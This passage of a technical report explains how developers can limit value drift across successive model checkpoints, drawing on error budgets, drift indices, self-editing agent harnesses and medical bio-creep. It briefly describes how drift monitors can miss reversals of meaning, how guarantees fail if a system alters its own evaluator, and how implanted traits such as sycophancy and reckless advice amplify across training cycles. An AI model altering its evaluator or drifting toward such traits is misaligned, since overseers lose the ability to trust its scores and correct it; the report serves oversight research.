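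Both figures are for a single round. To have an 80% chance of passing all ten rounds, an unchanged model needs about a 98% chance in each, which roughly doubles the number of prompts under either approach. Using the same prompts for both models narrows the gap between the approaches, because consecutive checkpoints rarely disagree. With the 2.3% disagreement rate from the earlier paired example, testing against the split margin takes about 5,700 prompts. Testing against the whole margin takes about 250 if M(t) and M(0) disagree on 10% of prompts, so the split margin still requires about 23 times as many.

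The calculation also assumes that the model hasn't changed. *Through the looking glass*, an introduction to non-inferiority trials, describes this as the usual assumption, but it is optimistic for a model that drifts. If the model actually loses 0.3 points each round, the loss is only 0.2 points smaller than the split margin, and the developer needs about 278,000 prompts per model. The comparison with M(0) also needs more prompts as the loss grows, reaching about 3,100 per model by round 10, when the model has lost 3 points.

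### When the drift budget runs out

A checkpoint will usually start to fail the test well before it has used up the budget, because the developer has to show that the loss is below 5 points. For example, with 1,000 requests per measurement, the model that loses 0.3 points per round passes 97% of the time at round 1 and about half the time at round 9, when the true loss is 2.7 points. At round 17, when the loss first exceeds 5 points, it passes 4% of the time. More requests per measurement would let the developer use more of the budget.

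A failed test may therefore mean only that there was too little data, so collecting more is reasonable. But the developer can't repeat an ordinary test until the checkpoint passes. If each attempt has a 5% chance of wrongly passing a checkpoint that is right at the limit, 14 independent attempts have about a 51% chance of passing it at least once. A betting test avoids this problem because the developer can keep adding data to it.

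If the loss is real, the developer can discard the round or train the model to refuse properly again, and then test the result against M(0) on fresh requests. Going back one checkpoint recovers very little of a loss that built up slowly. If the developer decides that the gains of the last few rounds justify a larger loss, it is better to raise the limit from 5 to 8 points below M(0), and record why, than to replace the anchor model.

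Replacing the anchor starts a new budget. If the developer does this every ten rounds, M(40) may be 20 points below M(0), with a refusal rate of 70%, even though every checkpoint stayed within 5 points of its current anchor. The budget then limits only the speed of drift. The developer is also likely to replace the anchor just when the old budget has run out, which makes the whole loss permanent.

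Resetting the anchor to M(10) is safe if M(10) refuses at least as often as M(0), because any later checkpoint no more than 5 points below M(10) is then also no more than 5 points below M(0). The developer has to establish with a test that M(10) refuses at least as often, since it could score higher by chance. This works for refusals because only a fall matters. For a value that can drift too far either way, such as how readily a model disagrees with its user, moving the anchor in either direction allows more total drift.

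### Which movement the budget limits

The budget also has to specify whether it limits the sum of the changes from each round or the net change from start to finish. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) tracked how a model's internal representations of generic inputs changed over seven rounds of training on different tasks. Successive rounds partly undid one another in every set-up. In one set-up, the squared changes from the seven rounds added up to 0.48, but the squared net change was only 0.07. A budget that counted every round's change would therefore have recorded nearly seven times as much drift as one that counted only the net change. The net change usually matters more for a deployed model.

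Some methods build a drift budget into training. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) selects training examples that help most with the target task while keeping the KL divergence from the base model small on a reference set of prompts. If the developer treats the newest checkpoint as the base in every round, the budget starts over, as a KL cap does after a reset.

*Drift-Constrained Optimization* (2026) avoids this by measuring all updates from one reference model and fixing the budget before training starts. It also reports that Qwen3-8B moved steadily further from the reference while being fine-tuned on 300,000 science questions and answers, but its average reasoning score never rose much above where it started.

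### SAHOO and the Goal Drift Index

*SAHOO* applies a drift limit to a model that revises its own work. In each cycle, the model (Qwen3-8B) answers a task, and the system scores the answer and writes the feedback into the prompt for the next attempt. The weights never change, so the experiment tests how to monitor a long series of revisions but can't show how values drift when training changes the model.

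The system compares each answer with the initial model's answer to the same task. The comparison produces a Goal Drift Index, a weighted sum of four components:

| Component | What it compares | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Meaning, as the distance between numerical representations of the two answers | 0.38 |
| Distributional | The spread of recent answers, in the same representation | 0.29 |
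| Structural | Length, number of lines, lists and code blocks | 0.21 |
| Lexical | How often each word appears | 0.12 |

The researchers fitted the weights and the threshold, 0.44, to human labels of drift in a calibration set of 18 tasks with three cycles each. A run stops under any of several conditions, including when the index passes the threshold, an answer breaks all its constraints, or quality stops changing.

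The main experiment covered 189 tasks, with 63 each in coding, maths and truthfulness, and up to 20 cycles per task. On a scale from 0 to 1, average quality rose from 0.67 to 0.80 in coding, from 0.69 to 0.81 in maths, and from 0.68 to 0.70 in truthfulness. The index averaged 0.32 in coding, 0.33 in maths and 0.35 in truthfulness, all below the threshold. All 170 constraint violations were in the truthfulness answers, and 91 of them were fabrications.

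The index is hard to interpret as a measure of values because it mixes style with content. Changes in wording and layout alone can contribute up to 0.33, three quarters of the threshold. A complete reversal of meaning can contribute at most 0.38 through the semantic component, so it can't trigger the alarm unless another component rises too. A model that starts putting its refusals in bullet points could score nearly as high as one that starts complying. For the 1,000 requests, it would be much better to limit the total change in the refusal rate.

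It is also unclear whether the limit kept drift below 0.44, because the researchers didn't run the same tasks without the safeguards. The paper gives conflicting figures for how many tasks converged (settled down within 20 cycles), with 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another. The accompanying count, 173 of 189, fits the higher figure, but a caption gives 72.5% as the share that did not converge, which fits the lower one. If the lower figure is right, most runs were still changing when they ended, and their later drift is unknown.

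### An error budget for every decision

Many systems that modify themselves keep a change if it raised the score. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) argues that an agent that does this hundreds of times on the same small test set is running uncontrolled repeated tests, and will collect changes that only looked good by chance.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, propose an error budget for such decisions. The name comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, a program that rewrites itself only after formally proving that the rewrite is useful. Such proofs are hard to find for systems that learn from noisy data, so the statistical version accepts a statistical test instead. In the September 2026 version of the paper, an update goes through these steps:

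1. The system proposes a change and may screen it on development data.
2. It freezes the current model, the candidate and the scoring rule.
3. It reserves part of the error budget before seeing any test results.
4. It compares the two models on fresh data and adopts the candidate only if the test shows an improvement.
5. It records the reserved amount as spent, even if the candidate fails.

For a total budget δ, attempt k can receive an allowance of

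α(k) = δ / [k(k+1)].

With δ = 5%, the first attempt gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. Since 1/[k(k+1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), the sum telescopes as the per-round changes did, and the allowances never add up to more than δ, however many attempts there are.

The proof is short. Call attempt k a false acceptance if the candidate is no better than the current model and the test accepts it anyway. The test guarantees that this has a probability of at most α(k). By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Therefore

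P(any false acceptance) ≤ α(1) + α(2) + α(3) + … ≤ δ.

The attempts don't have to be independent, which matters because each candidate depends on what the system accepted earlier. But each test has to be valid given everything that happened before it. That condition fails if someone chooses the candidate after looking at the test data, or if the system can alter its own evaluator.

Wu and colleagues tested the rule on a program that computes integrals numerically, where they could work out exactly whether each change helped. They simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds at each of two accuracy requirements. These are the results for the looser one:

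| Rule | Runs with a false acceptance | Final success rate | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it if eight quick comparisons favour it | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Confirm each change at the 5% level | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Confirm with the shrinking error budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |

The error budget eliminated false acceptances but used 8.9 times as many comparisons as quick screening. Ordinary confirmation at a fixed 5% level did just as well with slightly fewer comparisons than the error budget. The benefit in this experiment therefore came from confirming each change on fresh data, and the shrinking allowances added nothing measurable. At the stricter accuracy requirement, even quick screening made no false acceptances, so the extra comparisons had no benefit.

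In simulations with noisier scores, the error budget reduced the share of runs with a false acceptance from 3.4–4.0% to 0.2% or less. But nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of changes with no effect, and the systems that used it improved less. In the setting with the weakest gains, they accepted an average of 0.32 useful changes per run, compared with 1.30 under ordinary confirmation.

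Wu and colleagues also tried the procedure on an image classifier they trained themselves. The first candidate beat its parent by 11.9 points in the confirmation test, and the system adopted it. The second had looked 0.43 points better on development data, but the gain vanished on 25,000 fresh comparisons, and the system rejected it. Both decisions were the desired ones, although a fixed 5% test would also have made them.

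### Why later tests detect less

A smaller allowance requires stronger evidence, so with the same amount of data, the system becomes less and less likely to accept a real improvement. Wu and colleagues calculated this effect for observations of either +1 or −1 with a true average of 0.10 and at most 512 observations per attempt. The table compares their betting test with the best that any test could achieve on the same data.

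| Attempt | Allowance | Power of their test | Best possible power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, at a fixed level | 5% | 28.7% | 73.3% |
| 1 | 2.5% | 23.6% | 62.0% |
| 2 | 0.83% | 15.1% | 44.8% |
| 10 | 0.045% | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| 40 | 0.003% | 1.0% | 4.0% |

By the tenth attempt, even the best possible test would miss this improvement 85% of the time. Wu and colleagues prove that, when the evidence per attempt is limited in a certain way, a system with such a budget will almost surely stop accepting changes eventually. Starting a fresh budget restores the test's power but gives up the lifetime guarantee on error, much as replacing the anchor gives up the guarantee on total drift. Ten budgets of 5% allow up to a 50% chance of at least one false acceptance.

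More data is a better remedy, and for refusals it is practical. The allowance shrinks quickly, but the number of prompts needed grows only roughly with the logarithm of its inverse. Testing the 5-point margin against M(0) with 80% power takes about 565 prompts per model at the first attempt, 1,250 at the tenth and 1,700 at the fortieth. A developer who knows the number of rounds in advance can instead divide the error budget equally among them. With ten rounds, each test gets 0.5% and needs about 840 prompts per model.

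Limiting the total error over ten rounds nearly doubles the number of prompts from the original 445. Splitting the drift margin as well would multiply the number by another hundred, to about 84,000. The developer should therefore divide the error budget among the rounds, but not the drift margin.

### When the previous checkpoint is a safe baseline

The Statistical Gödel Machine compares each candidate only with the current model, never with the original. It can do this because it demands a strict improvement on one fixed score, which Wu and colleagues write as U. If every acceptance is correct, then

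U(M(3)) > U(M(2)) > U(M(1)) > U(M(0)).

"Greater than" is transitive, so M(3) is also better than M(0). Rejected candidates leave the model unchanged. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, the score never falls, and there is no slow loss on that score for an anchor comparison to find.

The guarantee no longer holds if the rule allows small losses. Suppose a candidate passes when U(new) > U(old) − 0.5 points. Twenty accepted updates then guarantee only that U(M(20)) > U(M(0)) − 10 points. The allowed losses add up even if every test gives the right answer, because "not much worse than" isn't transitive. Wu and colleagues make this point about their own framework. Regulators face the same problem when they approve successive updates to medical software.

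The scoring method must also stay the same. A new judge or a revised specification changes U and breaks the chain. A judge that compares two answers side by side without scoring them also breaks it, because its preferences may be circular. It could prefer M(1) to M(0) for being friendlier, M(2) to M(1) for being more accurate, and M(0) to M(2) for being shorter.

Even an unbroken chain protects only the score it tests. Suppose that score, U, is the average of a coding score and the refusal rate, and each round raises the coding score by 1 point and lowers the refusal rate by 0.5 points. U rises by 0.25 points per round, so the system correctly accepts every round, even though the refusal rate has fallen 5 points after ten of them.

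The developer could demand a strict improvement in refusals too, but that would block most useful work. There is no reason to expect a round of training meant to improve coding to raise the refusal rate, and a model already at 97% has little room to improve. Proving a gain of 0.3 points would also take about 124,000 prompts per model. In practice, a developer will probably demand improvement on the skill that the round was meant to teach and tolerate small losses on everything else, including values. Those losses can accumulate over many rounds, so the developer needs to compare the model's values with those of the anchor model.

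### Budgets for agents that edit themselves

Two papers from 2026 develop these ideas for AI agents that improve by editing their own harness, meaning the prompts, tools and code around a language model whose weights stay fixed.

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, uses an error budget that doesn't require a fixed number of rounds, and stops all further edits to the harness once the budget is used up. Sengupta notes that one obvious-looking schedule of allowances adds up to 1.69 times the intended total, which would turn a 5% budget into 8.5%.

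The test for harness edits compares the new agent with the current one and accepts an edit if the lower bound on its gain is at least −0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1. It therefore allows a loss of up to 0.02 per edit, and 20 accepted edits could in principle lower the score by 0.40. Sengupta adds separate checks against fixed references, including one that reruns past tasks and compares the results with the best earlier results. But these checks apply to updates to other parts of the system, so they wouldn't block a harness edit that causes a small loss.

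The check on past tasks also shows the effect of basing a drift limit on too little data. It keeps only four tasks by default, so Sengupta's formula gives an allowance for uncertainty of at least 0.68 on the same 0-to-1 scale, even if nothing has changed. The default limit of 0.1 would have blocked every update, and Sengupta raised it to 1.1 for the live runs.

In a trial on 52 software tasks, the test for harness edits accepted none. The agent still solved 36 tasks, compared with 29 for a control run with all the algorithms switched off. Without any edits, it was effectively running the control configuration again, and Sengupta attributes the difference to chance. A developer who kept whatever scored higher would have counted the seven extra tasks as progress. Sengupta says that the individual statistical methods are proven but the safety of the combination is not.

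*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; also circulated as *Safe Harness Self-Evolution*) allows losses on some tasks as long as the overall score improves. Suppose an agent fails 20% of its tasks, and an edit may change its average performance on the other 80% by up to 2 points. In the worst case, that change lowers the overall score by 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points. The edit passes only if its gains on the failed tasks add more than 1.6 points to the overall score, after an allowance for measurement error.

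Each accepted edit must improve the overall score, so the guaranteed gains add up to an improvement over the first agent. Cai and colleagues prove that this holds within a total error budget. They also give an upper bound on how much performance on individual tasks has changed since the start, counting both gains and losses. This bound grows with the accepted edits and can reach its maximum, where it no longer rules out any amount of change.

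Their rule stops working when an agent already succeeds on nearly all its tasks. An agent with a 99% success rate can gain at most 1 point, but an allowed change of 2 points on the tasks it already does well could lower its overall success rate by 1.98 points, so no edit can pass, even a harmless one. Measuring each candidate's actual losses instead of assuming the worst solves this, but it takes more test runs as the remaining gains shrink. In the worst case, halving the room for improvement at least doubles the minimum number of runs.

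In a data-science experiment, Cai and colleagues generated 288 candidate edits. The original validation approved only two, but when they later tested the candidates on separate tasks, about a third appeared to meet the target for gains and losses. They examined one rejected edit more closely and found that it raised the success rate on those tasks by at least 5.6 points. Validation had rejected it because, with 48 test tasks, the lower bound on its gain from failed tasks was 3.8 points and the rule required 5.

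## Evidence from medicine: drugs, devices and simulated software updates

Regulators of drugs and medical devices approve long series of products, each by comparison with an earlier one. They face the same choice of baseline as a developer who approves successive checkpoints, and they have had longer to see what can go wrong.

### Bio-creep in drug trials

If no effective treatment exists, a trial can compare a new drug with a placebo. Once an effective treatment exists, withholding it may be unethical, and the new drug may have little room to improve on it. Researchers then often run a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether the new drug is worse than the standard treatment by less than a fixed margin. Mo, Lim and colleagues (2020) explain in *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* that the margin is the loss of efficacy people will accept in return for other advantages, such as better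 safety, more convenience or a lower price.

Suppose drug A cures 80% of patients and the margin is 5 points. Drug B cures 77%, passes its trial and becomes the standard treatment. Drug C cures 74% and passes against B, and drug D cures 71% and passes against C. Each new drug passed its own trial, but D is 9 points worse than A and would have failed a direct comparison, a problem researchers call bio-creep.

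In *A victim of its own progress*, Lev, Borovoi and colleagues (2026) warn of this problem in migraine prevention, where several drugs of one class have similar but not identical effects. If a trial compares drug C only with drug B, nobody checks how much of drug A's original advantage over placebo is left. Their argument is based on how the trials are designed, not on a measured decline.

Careless trials increase the risk. Some patients end up taking the other group's treatment, which makes the two groups' results more alike. This makes a superiority trial less likely to succeed, but in a non-inferiority trial it hides the new drug's weakness. According to Mo and colleagues, if 10% of patients switch, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior drug can rise from 2.5% to as much as 8–10%. They also consider four trials in a row, with drugs that are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than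 the original treatment. If all patients take their assigned drug, the first drug has a 2% chance of acceptance. If 30% of each group switches, there is a 7% chance that even the last drug becomes the standard treatment.

A poor judge can have the same effect on a comparison of checkpoints. If it mislabels a random 15% of answers, a true loss of 5 points is measured as 5 × (1 − 2 × 0.15) = 3.5 points. Subtracting one checkpoint's score from the other would remove a constant error, but it doesn't remove this one. A probe set so easy that both checkpoints refuse everything hides the loss completely.

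### What the trial records show

Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?*, looked at registered trials carried out between 2000 and 2007 and found results for 63 of the 74 that had finished. On average, the new treatments did better than the standard ones, and Beryl and Vach concluded that a general decline was not imminent.

Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, asked whether the margins in use were tight enough to keep out worse treatments. They collected 174 trials, 62 from registers and 112 from four leading medical journals. The median margin for yes-or-no outcomes was 10 percentage points. They simulated each trial 10,000 times at its real size and margin, drawing the new treatment's true effect from an assumed distribution, and counted how many of the accepted treatments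 were truly worse than the standard. They did this under three assumptions about the treatments that enter such trials.

| Truly worse among all treatments tested (assumed) | Truly worse among accepted treatments (average) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 36% |
| 69% | 52% |
| 84% | 68% |

Gladstone and Vach focus on the middle row. Under that row's assumption, a new treatment that passed the median trial had a 56% chance of being worse than the old one, and that chance was above 50% for 64% of the trials. The 56% is a probability, not an average loss of efficacy or a count of bad drugs approved. It depends on the assumed 69% and treats a tiny loss the same as a large one.

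The study therefore shows that the conditions for bio-creep exist, but not that it has happened. It doesn't follow any chain of drugs in which each became the comparator for the next. Gladstone and Vach also cite two analyses, one of them their own, that estimate the average true effect of new treatments in non-inferiority trials to be close to zero. That fits the first row of the table better than the second. If that estimate is right, the trials filter out more bad treatments than good ones, and the standard of care should slowly improve.

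But an average over all of medicine can hide a decline in one field. Under the middle assumption, the median chance of having accepted a worse treatment was 40% in cancer trials and 63% in both psychiatry and diabetes trials. Trials with death as the main outcome had tighter margins than other trials, so researchers seem to be more careful when more is at stake.

### Margins tied to the original evidence

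The usual remedy is to base the margin on how much better the original treatment was than a placebo. According to Gladstone and Vach, guidelines from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its European counterpart typically aim to preserve at least half of that advantage.

Suppose a placebo helps 40% of patients and drug A helps 60%. To preserve half of A's 20-point advantage, any later drug must help at least 50%. Drug B helps 54% and passes. If the next trial allowed another 10-point loss, measured from B, a drug that helps only 44% could pass, just 4 points better than the placebo. Lev and colleagues recommend tying each margin at least partly to the placebo-controlled trials of the original drug. This sets a drift budget anchored to those trials. With the limit kept at 50%, drug C can be at most 4 points worse than B.

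The remedy assumes that drug A still works as well as it did in those trials. An antibiotic, for example, may have become less effective because bacteria have grown resistant to it. Lev and colleagues suggest adding a small or short placebo group to new trials to check directly whether the drug still has its old advantage over placebo. A model developer has an easier task, because they can run a frozen copy of M(0) on today's prompts in the same session as the new checkpoint.

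As a further limit, Gladstone and Vach propose choosing the margin so that an accepted treatment is more likely to be better than worse, even if 69% of the treatments tested are worse. For a standard treatment that works 90% of the time, their margin is 4 or 5 percentage points, depending on the size of the trial. This margin makes each step safer but doesn't limit the total loss, because the comparator can still change after every trial.

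### Predicate creep in medical devices

Most medical devices of moderate risk reach the US market through a process called 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer has to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate, but doesn't have to prove directly that it is safe and effective. The new device can then serve as a predicate for the next. *Left to Their Own Devices* (Hines, Lurie and colleagues, 2010) reports that only 10–15% of these submissions contain any clinical data.

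They describe one chain in detail:

1. In 1995, the FDA cleared the Remedi HS system, a kit that tests for illegal drugs.
2. In 2005, it cleared software that helps to diagnose autoimmune disorders, with the drug-testing kit as its predicate.
3. In 2008, it cleared the Pathwork Tissue of Origin Test, which compares a tumour's gene activity with that of 15 common tumours to find out where the cancer began. Its predicate was the autoimmune software.

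All three devices use a computer program to compare a sample with a database, which was enough to link each device to the one before. But a test for illegal drugs provides almost no evidence that a cancer test works. Hines and colleagues call this predicate creep. They chose their cases as illustrations, so the chain isn't evidence of how common the problem is.

Bio-creep lowers performance on a fixed measure, such as the share of patients cured. In predicate creep, what needs to be measured can also change. By 2008, no single test made sense for both the first device and the last. A developer runs into a similar problem when a new model can do tasks that the anchor model can't attempt.

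Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, traced the ancestry of the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot the FDA cleared in 2009. They found 50 devices in 15 product categories, going back to a tissue-freezing system from 1981. The ancestors also included ordinary keyhole-surgery instruments, cutting tools that use an electric current, and a surgical sponge. Much of the change came from combining several predicates in one device, so a single chain of small steps explains only part of it.

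They didn't test whether any of this made the robot less safe. They argue that devices can't improve without some creep, and that a change of product category can have purely administrative reasons. But they also cite an earlier study of a metal-on-metal hip implant. The implant's manufacturer combined three features from three accepted devices, and the implant reached the market without clinical testing of the combination. It shed metal particles, and the manufacturer had to recall it. A developer who picks a different earlier checkpoint as the baseline for each score could likewise approve a combination of weaknesses that no earlier model had.

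The U.S. Code now blocks one route to predicate creep. Since December 2022, a manufacturer can get advance permission for a set of planned changes and then make them without a new submission each time. Only the version from before those changes (version zero) may serve as a predicate, so after ten planned updates, the next device still has to match version zero. The law therefore sets an anchor baseline, although version zero may itself be the latest in a long chain of predicates.

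The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) extends this approach to AI-enabled devices. It recommends that the plan describe the planned changes, the methods for developing and validating them, and their likely impact. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the manufacturer's application to market the device.

### Rules for approving software updates

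*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulates several automatic rules for approving updates of this kind. The software in the simulations classifies patients as having a disease or not, and it is scored on sensitivity, the share of ill patients it correctly identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears.

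At each time point, the manufacturer proposes a new version, and the rule decides whether to approve it, using data from new patients. An update counts as acceptable if it is better on at least one score and no more than 5 points worse on the other. The main rules differ in what they compare it with:

- Reset compares it with the most recently approved version.
- Baseline compares it with the original version.
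- BAC, short for "bad approval count", compares it with every version approved so far.

Reset and Baseline run each test at the 5% level. BAC also caps the expected number of bad approvals at 0.2 in any window of 15 time points. An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any previously approved version, even if it is acceptable compared with the latest. Divided evenly among 15 proposals, the cap would allow about a 1.3% chance of a bad approval for each.

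Comparing a proposal with more versions doesn't use up more of this budget, and it can only make a bad approval less likely. BAC tests the proposal against the oldest approved version first and moves on to the next only if the proposal passes. A bad proposal is approved only if it passes every comparison, including the one it should fail, so the chance of approving it is no greater than the error rate of that single test.

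### Where each rule fails

In one simulation of 200 time points, Feng and colleagues tried to provoke bio-creep. Each proposal was 2.5 points worse on one score and 1.25 points better on the other, and the scores swapped roles each time. Every proposal was acceptable compared with the current version, but after two approvals both scores had fallen by 1.25 points.

In another simulation, the proposals improved for 15 time points, then alternated between ten time points of decline and ten of improvement until time point 100. Feng and colleagues consider this more realistic, since few manufacturers would submit only bad updates. They ran each simulation 50 times. The table gives the average results, with specificity listed before sensitivity.

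| Rule | Worsening proposals: final scores | Updates approved | Rising and falling proposals: final scores | Updates approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | 0.787 / 0.788 | 0 | 0.697 / 0.697 | 0 |
| Reset | 0.719 / 0.715 | 8.9 | 0.801 / 0.801 | 2.7 |
| Baseline | 0.778 / 0.779 | 1.2 | 0.749 / 0.749 | 42.4 |
| BAC | 0.781 / 0.778 | 1.0 | 0.799 / 0.799 | 1.9 |

When the proposed updates got worse over time, Reset lost about 7 points on both scores, more than the 5-point margin, because each approval lowered the standard for the next. Baseline stopped the decline because the original model was good and remained the standard.

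When the quality of the proposals rose and fell, the original version was poor, so once the proposals had improved well beyond it, Baseline accepted almost any update, including versions much worse than the one in use. It approved about 42 updates, and the version in use improved and worsened with the proposals. Reset did well because it compared each proposal with a good recent version. Sensitivity and specificity seem to have fallen together in the bad periods, so a declining proposal improved on neither and Reset could reject it. Reset is weak when an update gains on one score and loses on another, which is common in post-training.

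BAC avoided both failures because its list of approved versions included both the original and the best one so far. For any score, a new version must be within the margin of the highest approved value:

v(new) ≥ max[v(approved versions)] − margin.

For example, suppose a developer has approved M(0) with a refusal rate of 90%, M(10) with 96% and M(20) with 93%. With a 5-point margin, Baseline would accept a refusal rate of 85%, and Reset would accept 88%. BAC requires 91%. The next approval can't lower that figure, so the total loss from the peak never exceeds 5 points if every test is correct. (The example leaves out noise and the requirement to improve on something.)

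This also makes BAC hard to satisfy after an intended change, because matching any old version still requires the old refusal rate until the developer rescores that version under the new rule.

With rising and falling proposals, the gap between Reset (0.801) and BAC (0.799) is too small to matter. Rare errors are also hard to measure with 50 runs. BAC made no bad approvals in either simulation, but zero in 50 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

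A recent system for medical AI uses two baselines instead of the full list. In *AEGIS*, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) retrained a model that outlines brain tumours on scans and checked each of 12 new versions on a fixed test set. The score, from 0 to 1, measured how closely the model's outline overlapped with the correct one. A version had to score at least 0.676, 0.05 below a fixed reference model's score, and match the last released version.

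The first two versions fell short of the fixed limit of 0.676. The next five passed, and the released score climbed from 0.690 to 0.742. The last five scored between 0.698 and 0.723, above the fixed limit, but the system rejected them because they were worse than the model already in use. This rule never lets the released score fall, so a version that at least matches the latest release also at least matches every earlier one. That would not hold if the rule allowed a margin for slightly lower scores. The comparison also made no allowance for noise, so if the 0.742 was partly luck, the system may have rejected versions that were just as good. Afdideh and colleagues present the system as a proof of concept with illustrative thresholds.

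### What caution costs

Two more simulations tested how quickly the rules approved good updates. In one, the manufacturer retrained the same simple model on a growing set of patients, so the gains were large at first and then levelled off. In the other, each proposal was 4 points better than the current version on both scores. The table gives the average specificity and sensitivity over the whole simulation, which are lower if good updates are approved late. The table also includes BABR, a variant of BAC that recovers part of its error budget whenever a version tests as clearly better than the previous best.

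| Rule | More training data | Large improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 0.928 / 0.922 | 0.790 / 0.790 |
| Baseline | 0.884 / 0.845 | 0.778 / 0.779 |
| Reset | 0.879 / 0.840 | 0.770 / 0.771 |
| BABR | 0.858 / 0.825 | 0.757 / 0.757 |
| BAC | 0.858 / 0.825 | 0.753 / 0.753 |

Approving everything is best when every proposal is good, but with worsening proposals it ended with software no better than guessing. BAC's average was 1.5 to 2.1 points below Reset's, because BAC needs stronger evidence and therefore more patients. BABR helped slightly when the improvements were large. When they were small, it rarely found a clear new best, so it regained little budget.

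The drawback was mostly delay, since by the end all the rules that allowed updates had reached nearly the same scores, about 0.95 in the first simulation and 0.80 in the second. The paper's text reports a 4% difference between the final models under BABR and Reset, but its table of results lists both at 0.802.

Feng and colleagues describe the loss of good updates as modest, which seems fair for these settings, but the simulations were short, at 40 and 20 time points. They acknowledge that no such rule can control errors indefinitely without losing a lot of improvement. They suggest that human experts do a thorough review every couple of years, with an automatic rule in between.

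### When conditions change

All of these results assume that the patients stay the same. Feng and colleagues also tested BAC on versions whose performance rose and fell over time, with every proposed version worse on average than the one in use. BAC still rejected almost all the proposals when the old and new versions rose and fell together. It failed when their cycles were offset, because a worse version then looked better for a while.

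In that setting, BAC approved an average of 0.8 updates per run and ended with both scores near 0.63, compared with 0.77 for keeping the original. These final scores exaggerate the harm, because they depend on where in the cycle the simulation stopped. Averaged over time, the scores were 0.687 for BAC and about 0.71 for the original, so BAC still did worse than making no updates. The list of approved versions couldn't help, because the data from one period no longer predicted which version would be better in the next.

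For a language model, the equivalent would be a change in what people ask. A new checkpoint might resist this month's tricks for getting harmful answers and then do worse than its predecessor against next month's. A frozen probe set avoids the statistical problem by keeping the requests the same, but its results may become less and less representative of real use. The developer can add new requests and rerun every approved model on them, whereas a hospital can't run new software on last year's patients if it needs a measurement nobody took.

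*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) proposes a more flexible method, which learns from incoming data how readily to approve updates and can decline to make a prediction, for a fixed penalty. If conditions change slowly enough, the average loss stays below that penalty plus a margin. Declining is safe for diagnostic software because a doctor can take over, but it isn't a neutral option for a language model facing a harmful request, because declining is the behaviour the developer wants to measure.

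### From sensitivity and specificity to values

The logic of these rules isn't specific to medicine, and it applies almost directly to refusals. The share of harmful requests that a model refuses corresponds to sensitivity, and the share of harmless requests that it answers corresponds to specificity. A developer who alternately corrects a model for refusing too much and for refusing too little could reproduce the decline seen in the simulation. If each correction lowers one score by 2.5 points and raises the other by 1.25, both scores fall over time, even though every step passes a comparison with the previous checkpoint. The simulation doesn't show how often this happens in real post-training, because Feng and colleagues designed their proposed updates to cause trouble.

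Most values don't have an endpoint as clear as sensitivity. A later diagnosis usually shows whether a patient had the disease, though even in medicine this can be difficult. Feng and colleagues give the example of a blood test for early cancer, where the true answer may take months, may vary between doctors and may never be available for some patients. But doctors at least agree on what the test should detect. Judges who apply a specification often disagree, as Zhang and colleagues found, and no later result shows which of them is right.

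The rules also depend on knowing which direction is better. Higher sensitivity is always an improvement if specificity stays the same. But a model that disagrees with its users more often may be more honest or merely more stubborn, so "no more than 5 points worse" has no clear meaning for the rate of disagreement. The developer would first have to choose a target range, and people with different views of good behaviour would choose different ones.

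Finally, the medical software in these simulations had to maintain only two scores, while a specification can cover hundreds of behaviours. Suppose a developer tests 50 of them separately, and a harmless update has a 98% chance of passing each test. If the tests are independent, the update has only a 36% chance of passing them all (0.98^50). If the developer averaged the scores instead, more updates would pass, but the average could hide a decline in a single behaviour.

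## Training experiments on whether drift accumulates in language models

The running example assumes that a model loses 0.3 points in every round. If real models rarely drift so steadily in one direction, an anchor model matters much less. Several groups have trained language models through successive rounds or stages and measured how their behaviour changed. Whether the changes accumulate seems to depend mostly on the kind of training.

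### Seven implanted traits

Roe and colleagues ran the most direct test. They fine-tuned an initial model on a small set of examples to implant one of seven traits, then put that model through repeated cycles of training on its predecessors' outputs. The traits were misalignment (reckless financial advice), sycophancy, hopelessness, cynicism about human nature, superstitious optimism, a mystical and effusive tone, and pessimism about NVIDIA's share price.

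The experiments used three kinds of training. In the first, each new model imitated its predecessor's chat answers. In the second, it imitated its predecessor's free-form documents, a small-scale stand-in for AI-written web pages that end up in training data. In both, every cycle restarted from the initial model. The third was preference training with DPO.

Under chat training, traits mostly persisted or faded. With enough data, the mystical tone lasted for at least 20 cycles without getting stronger. The exceptions, where a trait did get stronger, were sensitive to small changes in the setup. Superstitious optimism rose sharply with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 generated answers per cycle, but with 26 seed examples it had almost disappeared by cycle 6.

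Document training gave similar results. Amplification occurred in 12 of 270 trials (about 4%) across three traits and four models. In the examples from the largest model, Qwen3-32B, traits grew when each cycle used 30 documents but persisted or faded when each used 50.

Roe and colleagues also repeated some of the chat runs that had amplified a trait, using new random seeds. The trait was amplified again in 43 of 170 repeats that kept the same seeded model, but in only 1 of 170 when they retrained the seeded model as well. The second result probably makes amplification look more fragile than it is. For hopelessness and sycophancy, a difference of two seed examples could determine whether the model acquired the trait at all, so many retrained models had no trait to amplify.

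### What counts as amplification

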